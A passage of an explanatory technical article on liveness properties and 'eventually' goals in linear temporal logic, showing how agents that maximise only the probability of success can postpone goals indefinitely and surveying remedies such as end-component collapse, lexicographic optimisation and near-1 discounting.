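# "Eventually" goals in temporal logic and agents that postpone them forever

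## What an "eventually" goal requires, and what it leaves open

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must hold along an infinite sequence of steps. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, including programs that never finish and so have no final output to check. Engineers now use it to specify software and robots, and researchers in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards) use it to set goals. Pnueli (1977) built his account on invariance, which means that something holds throughout an execution, and eventuality, which means that one thing follows another at some later time. He called eventuality the "even more important" concept.

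A goal of the form "eventually X" is met however late X happens, so it doesn't require action at any particular moment. This seldom matters for a program whose code is already written, but an agent that picks its actions solely to meet the goal can postpone X forever, never meeting the goal even though it remains achievable at every step.

### Runs and operators

A robot stands next to a button, and at each step it either waits or presses the button. A run is the resulting infinite sequence of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$, and each state is labeled with the atomic propositions, or basic facts, that hold in it. This example needs only one, *pressed*, which is true in $s_n$ exactly when the robot presses the button at step $n$.

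LTL builds formulas from atomic propositions using "not", "and" and two temporal operators, next (X) and until (U). The rules below follow *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026). Here $t$ is a run, and $t_{|i}$ is the same run with its first $i$ states removed.

- $t$ satisfies $p$ if $p$ is true in the first state of $t$.
- $t$ satisfies $X\varphi$ if $t_{|1}$ satisfies $\varphi$.
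- $t$ satisfies $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ if there is some $i$ such that $t_{|i}$ satisfies $\psi$, and $t_{|j}$ satisfies $\varphi$ for every $j < i$.

The other operators are abbreviations. "Eventually $\varphi$", written $F\varphi$ or $\Diamond\varphi$, stands for *true* $U\,\varphi$. "Always $\varphi$", written $G\varphi$ or $\Box\varphi$, stands for $\neg F\neg\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ never fails. Combining the two gives $GF\varphi$, "infinitely often" (at every point, $\varphi$ holds at some later point), and $FG\varphi$, "from some point on, forever".

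In one run the robot presses at step 1, and in another it first presses at step 1,000,000. The formula $F\,\textit{pressed}$ holds on a run if *pressed* is true in $s_i$ for some $i$. Both runs satisfy it, the first with $i = 1$ and the second with $i = 1{,}000{,}000$. Neither run satisfies it better, because the result doesn't depend on which $i$ makes *pressed* true.

A run on which the robot never presses violates the formula, because the formula requires some step $i$ at which it presses. But the violation doesn't happen at any particular step. After $n$ steps of waiting, the robot could still press at step $n+1$ and satisfy the formula.

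Tracking what remains of the goal during a run shows the same thing. $F\,\textit{pressed}$ is equivalent to $\textit{pressed} \lor X F\,\textit{pressed}$, which means that either the press comes now or the same requirement applies from the next step on. Programs that monitor running systems use such equivalences in a technique called formula progression, which replaces the formula after each observed state with whatever is left to satisfy. Amjad and colleagues proved that the technique agrees exactly with what a finite history can settle. While the robot waits, progression leaves $F\,\textit{pressed}$ unchanged. After a million steps, the robot has the same obligation it started with, and nothing in the formula shows that time has passed.

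This can also be stated geometrically. Let the distance between two different runs be $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of initial states on which they agree. The run in which the first press comes at step $n$ is then at distance $2^{-n}$ from the run with no press. As $n$ grows, these runs converge to the run with no press, which fails the goal even though every run in the sequence satisfies it.

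### Safety and liveness

The button goal belongs to a class that computer scientists call liveness properties, as opposed to safety properties. Leslie Lamport, a founder of the theory of concurrent programs, introduced both terms in 1977 with an informal gloss: safety means that some "bad thing" does not happen, and liveness means that some "good thing" does. The exact definition of liveness came eight years later, from Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who set it beside a definition of safety. They treat a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, namely the sequences that have it. (A program that stops fits in as well; they repeat its final state forever.) Let $S^\omega$ be the set of all infinite sequences and $S^*$ the set of all finite ones, and let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if

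$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i\ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

and $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \in P.$$

Every violation of a safety property has an identifiable point after which nothing can repair it. With a liveness property, "no partial execution is irremediable," meaning that whatever has happened so far, some continuation still satisfies the property. Alpern and Schneider argued that the definition of liveness could not be any looser. If even one finite history had no continuation that satisfied a supposed liveness property, that history would be a bad thing that the property forbids, and the property would be partly a safety property.

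$F\,\textit{pressed}$ passes the liveness test at once, since any finite history becomes a success if a press follows. It fails the safety test on the run that waits forever. (Add a deadline, such as "press within ten steps", and the goal becomes a safety property.)

The classes differ in what a finite history can settle, as several formulas about the same robot show. Suppose the room also has a door and the button can jam.

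| Formula | Can a finite history confirm it? | Can a finite history refute it? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F\,\textit{pressed}$ | Yes, at the first press | No | Liveness |
| $G\,\neg\textit{jammed}$ | No | Yes, at the first jam | Safety |
| $\textit{shut}\ U\,\textit{pressed}$ | Yes, if the door stays shut until the press | Yes, if the door opens before any press | Neither |
| $GF\,\textit{pressed}$ | No | No | Liveness |

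The property in the bottom row is the hardest to check by observation, because a robot that has pressed a million times may stop tomorrow and one that has never pressed may start. Amjad and colleagues give the standard engineering case, $G(\textit{request} \to F\,\textit{acknowledge})$, which requires that an acknowledgement follow every request. After any finite history, the run will violate the property if only requests follow and satisfy it if only acknowledgements follow. A monitor can therefore never report success or failure.

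The third row combines a safety requirement, that the door does not open before the press, with a liveness requirement, that the press eventually comes. Alpern and Schneider showed how to separate the two, and their main theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

The proof is short. Given $P$, let $\overline{P}$ be the smallest safety property that contains it. Concretely, $\overline{P}$ consists of all runs whose every finite opening is also the opening of some run in $P$. Let $L$ be the set of all runs except those in $\overline{P}$ but outside $P$. Then $\overline{P} \cap L = P$, because intersecting with $L$ removes exactly the runs that $\overline{P}$ had added. It remains to check that $L$ is a liveness property, so take any finite history $\alpha$. If some continuation of $\alpha$ lies in $P$, that continuation also lies in $L$.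 If none does, then no continuation of $\alpha$ lies in $\overline{P}$ either, so all of them lie in $L$. (Alpern and Schneider put the argument in terms of topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties the dense ones. Amjad and colleagues have since proved the theorem again by a different route, with a computer checking every step.)

A lecture text, *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), illustrates the theorem with an example that fits the button well. Write 0 for a wait and 1 for a press, and let $P$ be the set of runs that wait for finitely many steps and then press forever, $0^n1^\omega$. The safety part forbids going back to 0 after a 1. It allows every run in $P$ and exactly one other, the run $0^\omega$ that waits forever, because every finite opening of that run is also the opening of some run in $P$. The liveness part excludes this run by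 requiring that some 1 occurs. (The *Notes* also allow runs that stop, so their liveness part is more complicated.) Only the liveness part, then, rules out endless postponement, since the safety part allows it despite containing everything that anyone could catch the robot violating.

The definition of liveness covers all conceivable continuations, including ones that the robot's surroundings would never allow. If the button's battery dies after ten steps, $F\,\textit{pressed}$ is still a liveness property, but a robot that has waited ten steps has failed for good. Machine closure rules this out. Lamport (2000), in *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, calls a safety property $S$ (here, the rules by which the system moves) and a further requirement $L$ *machine closed* if every finite sequence that obeys $S$ extends to an infinite one that satisfies both. A machine-closed system, in his phrase, can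 never "paint itself into a corner". Endless postponement is easiest in such systems, because nothing the robot does or omits can put the goal out of reach.

Liveness goals that are each achievable alone may not be achievable together. For example, $FG\,\textit{pressed}$ and $FG\,\neg\textit{pressed}$ are both liveness properties, so any finite history can be extended to satisfy either one, but no run satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider used a pair of this kind to prove that, as long as there are at least two states, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties.

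### Why designers leave out the date

Writing "within ten steps" instead of "eventually" would set a limit on lateness. The people who developed these logics knew they could do this and had reasons for using "eventually".

One reason is that the number of steps depends on the model. One engineer may describe the robot's arm movement as a single transition and another may split it into forty. $F\,\textit{pressed}$ has the same truth value in both descriptions, while "within ten steps" may be true in one and false in the other. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009), in *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, count this independence from the granularity of transitions as one of the two main strengths of the classical formulation. The other is simplicity, since nobody has to work out complicated time bounds.

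A related reason to leave out time limits is that they would have to change with the hardware and the scheduling policy. Two processes may take turns on one processor or run on two processors of different speeds. *Finitary Fairness* (Alur and Henzinger, 1998) explains that "eventually" abstracts from these differences and covers every acceptable scheduler and every processor that completes each operation in finite time. The designer therefore doesn't need to estimate delays for machines that haven't been chosen yet.

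Designers use the same abstraction in their assumptions about the system itself. Weak fairness on an action $A$ is the formula $FG(\textit{enabled } A) \to GF A$. If $A$ becomes possible and stays possible forever, then it happens infinitely often. This rules out a scheduler that ignores a process forever, but it doesn't limit how long the process waits for its turn. Lamport (2025) reports in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that the field settled on this deliberately, after some had proposed that each process should get a fair share of processor time.

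In the 2000 paper, Lamport called liveness properties "inherently problematic" because only an infinite observation could establish whether a real system has one. He wrote that people want a program that terminates within 100 years, but proving this would need "distracting timing assumptions", so they prove the weaker claim that it terminates eventually. In his later book, he makes the same concession, with a billion years in place of a hundred, but defends the practice because a proof of termination at least excludes the worst case, a program that never terminates. He adds that writing the proof requires understanding what the program must do to finish, which helps in judging whether it will finish in time.

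That defence works well for verification, where the formula is used to check a program that someone has already written, presumably with some care for speed. It works much less well when an algorithm derives an agent's behaviour from the formula. If the formula doesn't require promptness, and nothing else in the method of choosing actions favours it, the agent may not act promptly.

### Agents, automata and rewards

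Deriving behaviour from a formula requires a model of the agent's world, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action. A labelling attaches atomic propositions to states. These definitions and the ones that follow come from *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026).

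The button example is an MDP with two states, "the robot has just waited" and "the robot has just pressed". In a slightly larger MDP, a robot patrols rooms A and B, which are joined by a corridor. It can stay in a room or leave, and in the corridor it can turn towards A or B. Its goal is to visit both rooms infinitely often, written $GF\,a \land GF\,b$.

A policy (or strategy) is a rule that maps each finite history to a choice of action, possibly a random one. Fixing the policy gives the MDP a probability distribution over runs, and a goal's satisfaction probability is the probability that the run satisfies it. The simplest policies, called *positional*, pick a single action based only on the current state. No positional policy completes the patrol, because the robot needs to remember which room is due. A positional policy would turn the same way in the corridor every time, so the robot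 would never return to the other room.

A Büchi automaton supplies that memory. It is a finite-state machine that reads an infinite sequence of labels one at a time and changes state as it goes. Some of its transitions are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts the sequence if it has a run that takes accepting transitions infinitely often. Two states are enough for $F\,\textit{pressed}$, "not yet" and "done". The automaton loops at "not yet" until a press, moves to "done", and loops there forever on accepting transitions. For the patrol, the states are "A next" and "B next". A visit to A switches the automaton from "A next" to "B next", a visit to B switches it back, and only the switch back is accepting. The switch back occurs infinitely often exactly when the robot visits both rooms infinitely often.

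A set of runs is called omega-regular if some Büchi automaton recognises it. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular set, but some omega-regular sets cannot be defined in LTL, so methods built on automata cover all of LTL and somewhat more.

The *product* of an MDP and an automaton runs the two in parallel. Each of its states pairs the robot's location with the automaton's state, such as (corridor, "B next"). Each move updates the location according to the MDP's probabilities and the automaton's state according to the location's label. The patrol product has $3 \times 2 = 6$ states. A positional policy now works. It turns towards A at (corridor, "A next") and towards B at (corridor, "B next"). In the original MDP, this is a policy with one bit of memory.

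A nondeterministic automaton may offer several transitions for the same label. In the product, the agent has to choose among them as it goes, but the right choice may depend on what happens later. The best satisfaction probability in the product can therefore be lower than the true one. To avoid this, Kazemi and colleagues use only automata that are "good for MDPs", meaning that the two probabilities are equal on every MDP. Every omega-regular goal has such an automaton, so the restriction excludes no goals.

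An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available in them, within which the agent can remain forever and travel from any state to any other. In the patrol, all six product states together form an end component, and it is an accepting one because it contains an accepting transition. Once the agent is inside an accepting end component, some policy satisfies the goal with probability 1. The standard method for computing an optimal policy therefore finds the largest accepting end components and then maximises the probability of reaching them. This turns a goal about infinite repetition into an "eventually" goal plus a policy to follow after arrival.

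However, reaching an accepting component does not guarantee that the agent meets the goal. In an MDP, an agent can postpone the goal forever by staying in an end component that has no accepting transition. The patrol's accepting component contains a smaller end component of this kind, with a single state, (room A, "B next"), and a single action, staying put. A robot that settles there never visits B, although B is always two moves away. In the button product, the state where the automaton is in "not yet", together with the action of waiting, forms another such end component.

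Most of reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards in place of formulas. The agent receives a reward $r_i$ at each step $i$, and the discounted reward of a policy is the expected value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,i-1} r_i,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number of at least 0 and below 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$. Pay the robot 1 for its first press and 0 otherwise, and a first press at step $n$ is worth $\gamma^{\,n-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ that comes to 1 at step 1, about 0.37 at step 100, and roughly $10^{-4365}$ at step 1,000,000. Never pressing is worth 0. Under $F\,\textit{pressed}$, a press at step 1,000,000 ranks exactly with a press at step 1. Under this reward it is, to any precision that a computer would ordinarily keep, worth the same as never pressing at all.

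## Press now or wait: an agent that only maximises the chance of success

Without the discounted reward, the robot chooses its actions only to maximise the probability that it ever presses the button. This is a reachability objective because it concerns only whether the robot ever reaches a target state, here *pressed*. The robot starts in the state *unpressed*. Pressing moves it to *pressed* and permanently meets the goal, while waiting leaves it in *unpressed*. Both actions are deterministic, and neither the robot nor the button wears out.

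The value $V(s)$ of a state is the highest probability of success that any policy achieves from there. Both states have value 1, since a robot in *unpressed* can succeed by pressing at once. The value of an action is the probability of success if the agent takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Pressing leads to *pressed*, so it has value 1. Waiting leads back to *unpressed*, so it has value 1 too. The Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the value of its best action, is here

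$$V(\textit{unpressed}) = \max\{V(\textit{pressed}),\ V(\textit{unpressed})\} = \max\{1, 1\}.$$

The usual way to choose actions by their values is to take, at each step, any action with the highest value. In *unpressed* this rule allows waiting, which leaves the robot in *unpressed*, where it may wait again. A robot that always waits follows the rule, yet its probability of success is 0. Waiting has value 1 only if a press follows, and the rule never requires the robot to press.

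Pressing for the first time at step $n$ has value 1 for every $n$. Pressing with probability 0.001 at each step also has value 1, because the chance that the robot still hasn't pressed after $n$ steps is $0.999^n$, which shrinks to zero. It is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. The expected wait is 1,000 steps. If the probability is one in a billion, the expected wait is a billion steps, but the value is still exactly 1. The value changes only if the probability is 0, in which case the robot never presses and the value is 0.

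### Keeping the value and collecting it

In *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) split optimality into two conditions, and waiting forever meets only the first. Their agent tries to hit a target before it hits a "cemetery" set of states from which it can't recover. After $n$ steps, its score is 1 if it has already hit the target, and otherwise the best probability of success still open to it. The expected score starts at the optimal value and never rises. A policy is *thrifty* if the expected score never falls, which means that no action reduces the best available chance of success. It is *equalizing* if the expected score converges to the policy's actual probability of success. A policy is optimal exactly when it is both thrifty and equalizing.

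If the robot waits forever, the count is 1 at every step because the robot can still press. This policy is thrifty, but it isn't equalizing because its actual probability of success is 0. If the robot instead presses with probability 0.001 at each step, the part of the count that depends on a future press is $0.999^n$ after $n$ steps. That part goes to zero as successes replace it, so the policy is optimal.

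Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros also proved that taking a highest-valued action in every state is optimal if every policy ends in the target or the cemetery after finitely many steps. The button example does not meet this condition.

An agent that wants to *avoid* a target doesn't have this problem. *Optimal Strategies in Infinite-state Stochastic Reachability Games* (2011) restates the known result that a player who minimises the chance of reaching the target plays optimally if and only if every move preserves the value. Avoidance is a safety goal, so an agent that never makes a losing move doesn't also have to reach anything.

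The same paper contains a classical example in which a tie-breaking rule couldn't help. In the button version, the button charges while the robot waits, so a press at step $n$ works with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, and a failed press ruins the button. The value is 1 at every step, since the robot can get arbitrarily close to certain success by waiting long enough. But any press is worth less than 1, so waiting is the *only* action that preserves the value. No optimal policy exists, and a robot that takes only value-preserving actions waits forever. The example needs infinitely many states, one for each level of charge. In a finite MDP, an optimal policy always exists, and the problem arises only from ties and errors in the computed values.

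### One equation, many solutions

Such errors are easy to produce. Suppose a press works with probability 1/2 and otherwise jams the button for good. The true value of *unpressed* is 1/2, and the Bellman equation becomes

$$V(\textit{unpressed}) = \max\{\tfrac12,\ V(\textit{unpressed})\}.$$

Every number from 1/2 to 1 solves the equation. If an algorithm settles on 0.8, pressing appears to be worth 0.5 and waiting 0.8, so the robot is no longer indifferent and strictly prefers to wait.

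Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, point out that this happens in general, since assigning 1 to every state always solves the equation, and the true probabilities are the least solution. To see why they are the least solution, let $B$ be the operation that replaces each state's value by the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with target states fixed at 1. If we start with 0 everywhere and apply $B$ repeatedly, the $n$th result is, apart from a shift of one in the counting, the best probability of reaching the target *within $n$ steps*. As $n$ grows, these probabilities rise to the true value. Now let $x$ be any solution between 0 and 1. Since $x \geq 0$ and $B$ preserves order, $x = B^n(x) \geq B^n(0)$ for every $n$. So $x$ is at least as large as the true value, and any excess corresponds to no chance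 of reaching the target in a finite number of steps.

Learning algorithms can run into the surplus solutions too. Q-learning keeps an estimate for each action and, after each step, moves it towards the reward received plus the best estimate in the next state. Suppose the button jams half the time, there is no discounting, and both estimates start at 1. Repeated presses move the estimate for pressing towards 0.5. Waiting earns no reward and returns the robot to the same state, where the best estimate is still the 1 for waiting, so that estimate never changes. *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond* (2020) also warns that undiscounted Q-learning may have several points of convergence and miss the optimal values.

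In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) showed that the Bellman equation can have more than one solution under a reward scheme that several published methods use for temporal-logic goals. In their three-state example, one action leads to an accepting state with value 1, and the other leads to a state that only loops back to itself. The equation for the loop is $V = V$, which any constant solves. If the solution used is 2, the agent picks the loop. They proved that the solution becomes unique if the scheme discounts at every state, or if the value is set to 0 wherever the agent can get stuck without accepting.

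### Bounds that never meet

Value iteration applies $B$ repeatedly. Starting from 0, it converges to the right values, but it has to stop after finitely many steps, and a lower bound alone doesn't show how far away the limit is. Bounded value iteration therefore runs a second sequence downwards from 1 and stops when the two are close, but in an MDP with end components this may never happen.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. From the initial state $s_0$, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise enters a pair of states, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that lead only to each other, so the true value of $s_0$ is 0.5. Both $s_1$ and $s_2$ start with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. Each update swaps their bounds, which are identical, so nothing changes, and the bounds at $s_0$ settle at 0.5 and 1.

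They use the standard repair, which collapses each maximal end component into a single state. Moves inside the component become self-loops, and the algorithm sets their value to 0 if the component contains no goal state. Moves out of it stay the same. The upper and lower bounds for the pair $s_1, s_2$ are then both 0, and the two bounds at $s_0$ meet at 0.5. In the button example, *unpressed* together with waiting is an end component. After the collapse, waiting has value 0 and pressing, the only exit, has value 1, so they are no longer tied.

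The robot still needs a policy for the original states. Palasamudram and colleagues pick the best exit from the component and treat the states where it is available as a new target to reach from the component's other states. They note that choosing at random, in those other states, among the actions that keep the robot in the component would give the same value, because a random walk in a finite end component eventually reaches the exit. Collapsing the component therefore guarantees that the robot leaves, but it may take a long time to do so.

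When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it also has to decide whether it is in an end component or just hasn't found the way out yet. If every exit has probability at least $p$, then $n$ tries of an action that has an exit will all miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^n$. This bound is at most $\delta$ when $n \geq \ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$. With $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the agent needs 688 tries of every action that appears to keep it inside.

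Collapsing takes less than quadratic time, according to *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025), although the iteration afterwards can still need exponentially many updates. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) instead leaves the component in place and "deflates" its upper bound to the value of its best exit, because it attributes all the complications to overestimating the value of staying inside.

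### Taking the action that gets closer

A more direct tie-breaker is to require progress: among the actions that preserve the value, take one that brings the target closer. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues made this precise in order to certify results, so that a simple program can check a claimed lower bound without repeating the computation. Let $x(s)$ be the claimed probability for each state. Allow only actions under which the expected value of $x$ at the next state is at least $x(s)$. Then give each state a rank: 0 for the target, and for any other state

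$$r(s) = 1 + \min_{a\ \text{allowed}}\ \min_{s'} r(s'),$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states to which $a$ may lead. The claim stands if $x \leq B(x)$ and every state with a positive claim has a finite rank.

With the reliable button and the claim $x(\textit{unpressed}) = 1$, both actions are allowed. Pressing gives $r = 1 + 0 = 1$, and waiting can't improve on that, so the robot presses. With the jamming button and the false claim of 0.8, pressing is not allowed because it yields only 0.5. Only waiting remains, and its equation $r = 1 + r$ has no finite solution, so the claim fails. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check that certificates of this kind are sound.

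If the values are the true ones, following the ranks is also enough to make a policy optimal. Every state with a positive value then has a path of value-preserving actions to the target, and the agent completes that path with at least some fixed probability. It therefore can't stay outside the target forever unless it reaches a state of value 0.

However, the rank counts the steps on the shortest path that could succeed, even if that path is very unlikely. Suppose the robot can jab at the button from where it stands, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting it each time, or walk up to it and press, which takes two steps and never fails. Both have value 1. The jab has rank 1 and the walk has rank 2, so a robot that follows the lowest rank keeps jabbing and takes 1,000 steps on average to hit the button.

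Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, measured how much time an agent can waste when it is indifferent to delay. They used Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice with holes, on which a robot tries to reach a gem. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. They used Storm, a popular program for verifying probabilistic systems, to find a strategy that maximises the probability of reaching the gem. The strategy it produced was optimal but took 345 steps on average, while other strategies with the same probability of success took 34. On stretches of ice without holes, wandering does not lower the probability of success, so such a strategy can look like a random walk.

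Their remedy optimises twice. It first computes the maximal probability of success and deletes every action that doesn't preserve it. Among the remaining strategies, it then minimises the expected number of steps to the target, counting only runs that reach it. Other runs have no arrival time, and some may be unavoidable, for example if the robot has to pass a hole and might fall in. The first step keeps actions such as standing still, which preserve the maximal probability but make no progress, and the second step removes them. The method needs only two calls to existing tools and runs in polynomial time. In the jabbing example, it sends the robot to the button on foot. It requires a model of the world that includes the probabilities.

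### A button that might break

The tie also disappears if waiting carries a risk. Let the button break for good with probability 1% during each wait. The equation becomes

$$V(\textit{unpressed}) = \max\{1,\ 0.99\,V(\textit{unpressed})\},$$

whose only solution is 1. Pressing is worth 1, waiting once is worth 0.99, and waiting $n$ steps before pressing is worth $0.99^n$: about 0.90 for ten steps and 0.37 for a hundred. The robot that presses with probability 0.001 per step used to be optimal. It now succeeds 9% of the time.

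The risk works because *unpressed* with waiting is no longer an end component. A robot that keeps waiting ends up with a broken button, so every policy now finishes with the button either pressed or broken, and the assumption that Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros needed holds again. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) describes the same distinction for shortest-path problems. "Proper" policies are sure to terminate from every starting state and behave well under the standard algorithms, while "improper" ones may cycle forever.

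If real buttons can break, the model should have included that risk from the start, and the robot was indifferent between pressing now and waiting because the risk was left out. A designer might instead invent the risk to make the robot act sooner, but it then usually has to apply to every step, including useful ones. With a 1% risk per step, a safe detour of 20 extra steps appears to reduce the chance of success by 18% ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$), and the robot will accept a real danger of almost that size to avoid the detour.

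### Discounting by very little

An invented breakdown risk of $1-\gamma$ per step is mathematically equivalent to a discount factor of $\gamma$. The obvious response to the detour problem is to move $\gamma$ so close to 1 that discounting only breaks ties. David Blackwell studied policies of this kind in 1962. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

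Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such policies do what the button needs, in tasks that pay a single reward of 1 when a checker confirms success and that stop after at most $H$ steps. Let $p(\pi)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds and $L(\pi)$ its average number of steps when it does. Its discounted reward is

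$$J_\gamma(\pi) = p(\pi)\bigl(1 - (1-\gamma)(L(\pi)-1)\bigr) + R, \qquad |R| \leq \tfrac12 (H-1)(H-2)(1-\gamma)^2.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, every term except $p(\pi)$ vanishes, so once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, a policy with a lower probability of success has a lower value. If two policies have equal $p$, the next term gives the one with the smaller $L$ a higher value. Every Blackwell-optimal policy therefore maximises the chance of success and, among the policies that do so, takes the fewest steps on average. At least one such policy exists whenever the agent chooses from a finite set of policies.

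Ayoub and colleagues tested this on language models that write out their reasoning before answering. Each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as a step, and the reward comes when the checker accepts the answer. Without discounting, a correct answer after 2,000 tokens earns the same as one after 200. The team trained four models on mathematics problems with and without a discount, which multiplied the reward for correctness by $\gamma$ once for each token of reasoning. Lengths below are average tokens per response.

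| Model | Test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Length, no discount | Length, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87% | 81.07% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80% | 64.55% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00% | 19.33% | 1,264 | 800 |
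| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.46% | 29.85% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00% | 59.50% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00% | 10.67% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.21% | 27.43% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.13% | 34.76% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter. Accuracy fell in three of the twelve comparisons, by 1.24 percentage points at most. So a good part of the undiscounted models' reasoning was doing nothing for their scores, which is what one would expect if training gave them no reason to stop. (They couldn't postpone the answer forever, since training cut responses off at a fixed length.)

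The gains in accuracy deserve less weight. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, and Phi-4's improvement over five runs was 8 more correct answers out of 150. Ayoub and colleagues also sometimes gave the discounted models more attempts during training to make up for their shorter responses. They chose each discount factor because it gave the shortest responses among settings that matched the undiscounted accuracy in training, so the table shows results for well-chosen discounts.

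A badly chosen discount can make the model less accurate. Discounting the whole response instead of only the reasoning lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 point, partly because the model sometimes shortened its answers by leaving zeros off long numbers. In further runs on a smaller model, lower discount factors kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy.

How close $\gamma$ must be to 1 depends on the task. Ayoub and colleagues give an example that reduces to a choice between a reliable policy, which always succeeds at step 3 or step 4, and a hasty one, which finishes at step 2 but succeeds only with probability $p$. If the reliable policy takes three steps half the time and four steps the other half, it earns $\tfrac12\gamma^2 + \tfrac12\gamma^3$, while the hasty one earns $p\gamma$. The reliable policy earns more when $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.932 if $p = 0.9$, but $\gamma$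 must exceed about 0.9993 if $p = 0.999$. A designer who doesn't know $p$ can't calculate the threshold in advance. In their experiments, Ayoub and colleagues searched for it by lowering $\gamma$ until accuracy began to fall.

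## A recurring duty that competes with a reward for doing something else

Suppose that at each step the robot either packs a box, for a reward of 1, or presses a button, for no reward. It must press the button infinitely often ($GF\,\textit{pressed}$) and, subject to that, collect as much discounted reward as possible. The example comes from *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), where the agent picks the letter $a$ for a reward of 1 or $b$ for no reward, and must pick $b$ infinitely often.

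When the robot had nothing else to do, pressing now and pressing later were tied. Here, later is strictly better. With a discount factor of 0.9, packing for $n$ steps and pressing ever after earns

$$1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1} = 10\,(1 - 0.9^n),$$

which is 6.51 for $n = 10$, 9.95 for $n = 50$ and 9.9997 for $n = 100$. Packing forever earns 10, but it breaks the duty. A policy that fulfils the duty can't earn 10, because a press at step $t$ costs $0.9^{\,t-1}$ and the duty requires infinitely many presses.

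So no best policy exists. If a policy fulfils the duty and has expected reward $V$, the robot can pack one box before starting on that policy. It still presses infinitely often, and it earns $1 + 0.9V$, which is more than $V$ whenever $V$ is below 10. The same change then improves the new policy, and so on without end. Remembering more of the past or choosing at random doesn't help.

Changing the discount factor doesn't help either. A discount factor very close to 1 got the robot to press promptly when the reward came from the press. Here the reward comes from the boxes, and a late press loses less discounted reward than an early one.

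Two runs that agree for their first $\ell$ steps differ in reward by at most $\gamma^\ell/(1-\gamma)$, so as $n$ grows, the rewards of the runs that pack for $n$ steps converge to the reward of the run that packs forever. The duty is a liveness property, and nothing the robot does puts the button out of reach, so it can always start fulfilling the duty later. The robot can therefore fulfill the duty and still get a reward as close as it likes to that of packing forever, but the duty rules out the one policy that would get the full reward.

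Competing aims don't always cause this trouble. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, studied an agent that must visit one set of states infinitely often with at least a given probability and, subject to that, maximises the probability of visiting another set infinitely often. They proved that an optimal policy exists whenever any policy meets the constraint. The agent may have to choose at random at the start between two policies, each of which needs one extra bit of memory to record which set it visited last. A robot with two buttons, for example, can alternate between them. Neither aim depends on how often the robot presses, so time spent on one button takes nothing away from the other. The packing reward does depend on how often it presses, because every press uses a step that would have earned reward.

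### Putting the duty first

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of a run and gives a reward on each transition, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier. Hahn and colleagues add a set of accepting transitions, as in a Büchi automaton, and call the result an *omega-regular reward machine*. The packing robot's machine needs only one state with two loops. The packing loop gives a reward of 1, and the pressing loop gives 0 and is accepting.

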